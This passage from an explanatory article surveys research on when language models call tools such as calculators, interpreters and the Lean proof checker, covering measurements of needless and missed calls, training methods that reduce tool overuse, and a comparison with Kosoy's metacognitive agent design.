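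In experiments with such data and a tool for rereading earlier text, the state space model Mamba trained on sums of up to five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. After training on multiplying numbers of up to ten digits by a single digit, it also multiplied 1,000-digit numbers without error, while Pythia, a transformer, was only 79% accurate at 20 digits. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves, Mamba trained on up to eight disks and solved 49% of puzzles with 12.

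*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) shows that slightly more memory in the model can replace a tool that has finitely many internal states and exchanges only a finite set of messages with the model. For a tool with 1,024 states, the extra memory is ten bits plus a small constant. But one very simple tool with unlimited memory is enough for the model to simulate any Turing machine. In these results the model does the computing and the tool provides memory, whereas in Kosoy's design the envelope does most of the computing for the core.

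### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is another computer that a model can call. The model submits a formal statement and a proposed proof, and Lean checks every step and either accepts the proof or reports where it fails. The model still has to find the proof, which is usually far harder than checking it.

An acceptance from Lean is more informative than a rejection. If Lean accepts the proof, the statement is a theorem, even if the model that wrote the proof is unreliable. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If Lean rejects the proof or the run reaches its time limit, the statement may still be true.

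An accepted proof that P1(n) = P2(n) for every n rules out even the rare exceptions that random tests would miss, which no number of ordinary runs can do. An agent could therefore sometimes use a proof checker to answer equivalence queries, but not always, because some programs agree on every input even though the checker's system contains no proof that they do.

Kosoy would not need to build logic into the core for this. The checker is one more program for the envelope to run, and the agent could learn from experience that the outputs of other programs fit the theorems the checker accepts.

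*T1* (2025) proves a small result about how a checker helps a model judge whether a + b = c. Without the checker, a near-optimal learner has to retain an amount of information about its training examples that grows as M³, where M is the number of values each of a, b and c can take. With a tool that checks sums, it need not retain any. The theorem is about memorising a table, so it does not cover the harder problem of finding a proof for the checker to accept.

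### Do models call when they are uncertain?

A call is worth making if the chance that it will improve the answer justifies the resources it uses, which is the idea behind the value of computation. To test whether models follow this rule, researchers must first measure what each model can do without the computer.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four small open models 4,000 arithmetic problems without a calculator, ten times each. They counted a model as needing the calculator for a problem if it got at least one of the ten answers wrong. They then offered the calculator and recorded who used it. From their counts, one can work out how often each model called in the two cases:

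| Model | Called when it needed the calculator | Called when it did not | Wrong decisions, all problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |

Three of the models called the calculator more often when they needed to, so their calls are somewhat related to their uncertainty. The smallest model called slightly less often when it needed to. The last column gives needless and missed calls equal weight, although a needless call to a free calculator wastes very little and a missed call can lead to a wrong answer. If missed calls are given more weight, Qwen3-8B did best, despite its many needless calls.

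Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and on arithmetic these could often tell whether a model needed the calculator. But late in the network, just before the model starts its reply, the direction that encodes need is nearly perpendicular to the direction that encodes calling. In most wrong decisions, the network contained the right signal but the model did not act on it.

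Calling a computer can also make a model less accurate. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers. Llama-3.2-3B used a calculator on 97% of the problems and solved 2% of them all. When Wu and colleagues allowed it to use the calculator on only 20% of the problems, it solved 14%. It often failed to write a valid expression or to use the result.

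Wu and colleagues then trained a small network to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed help, and used these predictions to decide when the model would call the tool. GPT-OSS-120B's score on GSM-Hard rose from 65% to 67%, with slightly fewer calls. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B's score fell from 51% to 43%, because it called the tool on 43% of problems instead of 5%. They could not reliably predict whether a call would help. Like the value of computation, this depends on what the tool will return, what the model will do with the result, and what the model can do alone.

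Web search needs separate treatment because it brings in facts about the world that the model could not have computed. In Wu and colleagues' test of describing people, places and other entities, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it could choose whether to search, which it did 32% of the time. Taking the better of the no-search and always-search scores for each question would have given 0.94. No model could achieve all of this gain, because part of it comes from picking the higher of two noisy scores after seeing both.

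Language models sometimes call tools that cannot help. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when none of the available tools was relevant to the question, leading models still made a call 19.8% of the time, and open models did so 37.5% of the time.

### Training models to call less

Instructions can reduce needless calls, but *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that prompts against calling also suppressed calls on hard tasks, where the models needed them. Asking the models to reason first sometimes sharply lowered accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described the call it was going to make and then did not make it.

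Training can make models more selective about when they call a tool. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, fine-tuned models on solutions that explain at each step whether a tool is necessary. They measured overuse as the share of all questions on which a model called a tool but could have answered correctly without it. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the training reduced this share from 66.2% to 37.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, while accuracy stayed at about 83%. On a harder set of maths problems, the share stayed at about 35%.

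ReTool's reward gave the model no reason to make fewer calls. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) changed the reward in *OTC* to favour correct answers that take fewer calls. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, a later version of the paper, reports up to 68.3% fewer calls at similar accuracy, and up to 215.4% more correct answers per call. These are nearly the same result, because a model that gives as many correct answers with 68.3% fewer calls gives about 215% more correct answers per call.

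Using the same penalty for every problem may discourage calls the model needs. *AdaTIR* (2026) tested its own version of OTC on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that accuracy fell, in one case by 14.2%. AdaTIR instead adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of the problem. On AIME 2024, it made 44.4% fewer calls than the baseline and scored 6.6 points higher, or about two of the 30 problems.

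Lin and Xu did the opposite and rewarded early calls. Their first attempt made training collapse. The algorithm scores each answer relative to others on the same problem, so when all the answers were correct, only the timing of the calls distinguished them, and about half of the correct answers got a negative score. After they fixed this, the model averaged 3.3 calls per problem instead of 1.3, with no clear change in accuracy on this test.

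### Compared part by part

| Part of a metacognitive agent | In a language model with an interpreter |
| --- | --- |
| Runs programs of its choice and sees the outputs | Present |
| Has explicit beliefs about outputs it has not seen | Absent; it is unknown how coherent its implicit beliefs are |
| Learns patterns among programs | Present within a context, but lasting only if something saves them |
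| Chooses queries by their value | Partly present, with many errors |
| Has a regret bound | Absent |

The interface is very close to Kosoy's. On a maths problem, the model's final answer is its external action and its code is a command to the envelope. If the model can also search the web, it receives program outputs and web pages as text in the same context. It has to tell them apart itself, even though a web page may change by tomorrow and a program's output should not.

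Beliefs are harder to compare. A language model gives a probability to any text that might come next, so before a program runs, one could read off the model's probability for each possible output. But nothing in the design makes these probabilities consistent. If program Q flips the bit that program P returns, the model's probability that P returns 1 should equal its probability that Q returns 0, but the two may differ. The model also has no credal sets for outputs it should leave open. The signals that Cheng and colleagues found concern whether the model can solve a problem by itself, not what a program will return.

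A language model with an interpreter could probably do some of what Kosoy's agent does in the guessing game. It could write scripts that run P1 and look for a fast equivalent, perhaps with L*. But what it learned would be in its context, so a new conversation would start without that knowledge unless the system had saved it in a file or a developer had trained the model on it. Kosoy's core, by contrast, would keep M and use it every morning.

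The theorems on tool use do not provide the missing regret bound, which would limit how much reward a model loses when it has to find out for itself which programs are worth running. Lin and Xu's theorem concerns which solutions a model can reach, and a solution that the model finds once in a thousand attempts counts as reachable if ε is 0.001. Malach and colleagues prove that a learner's error stays small, but their training data already contains the right sequence of calls.
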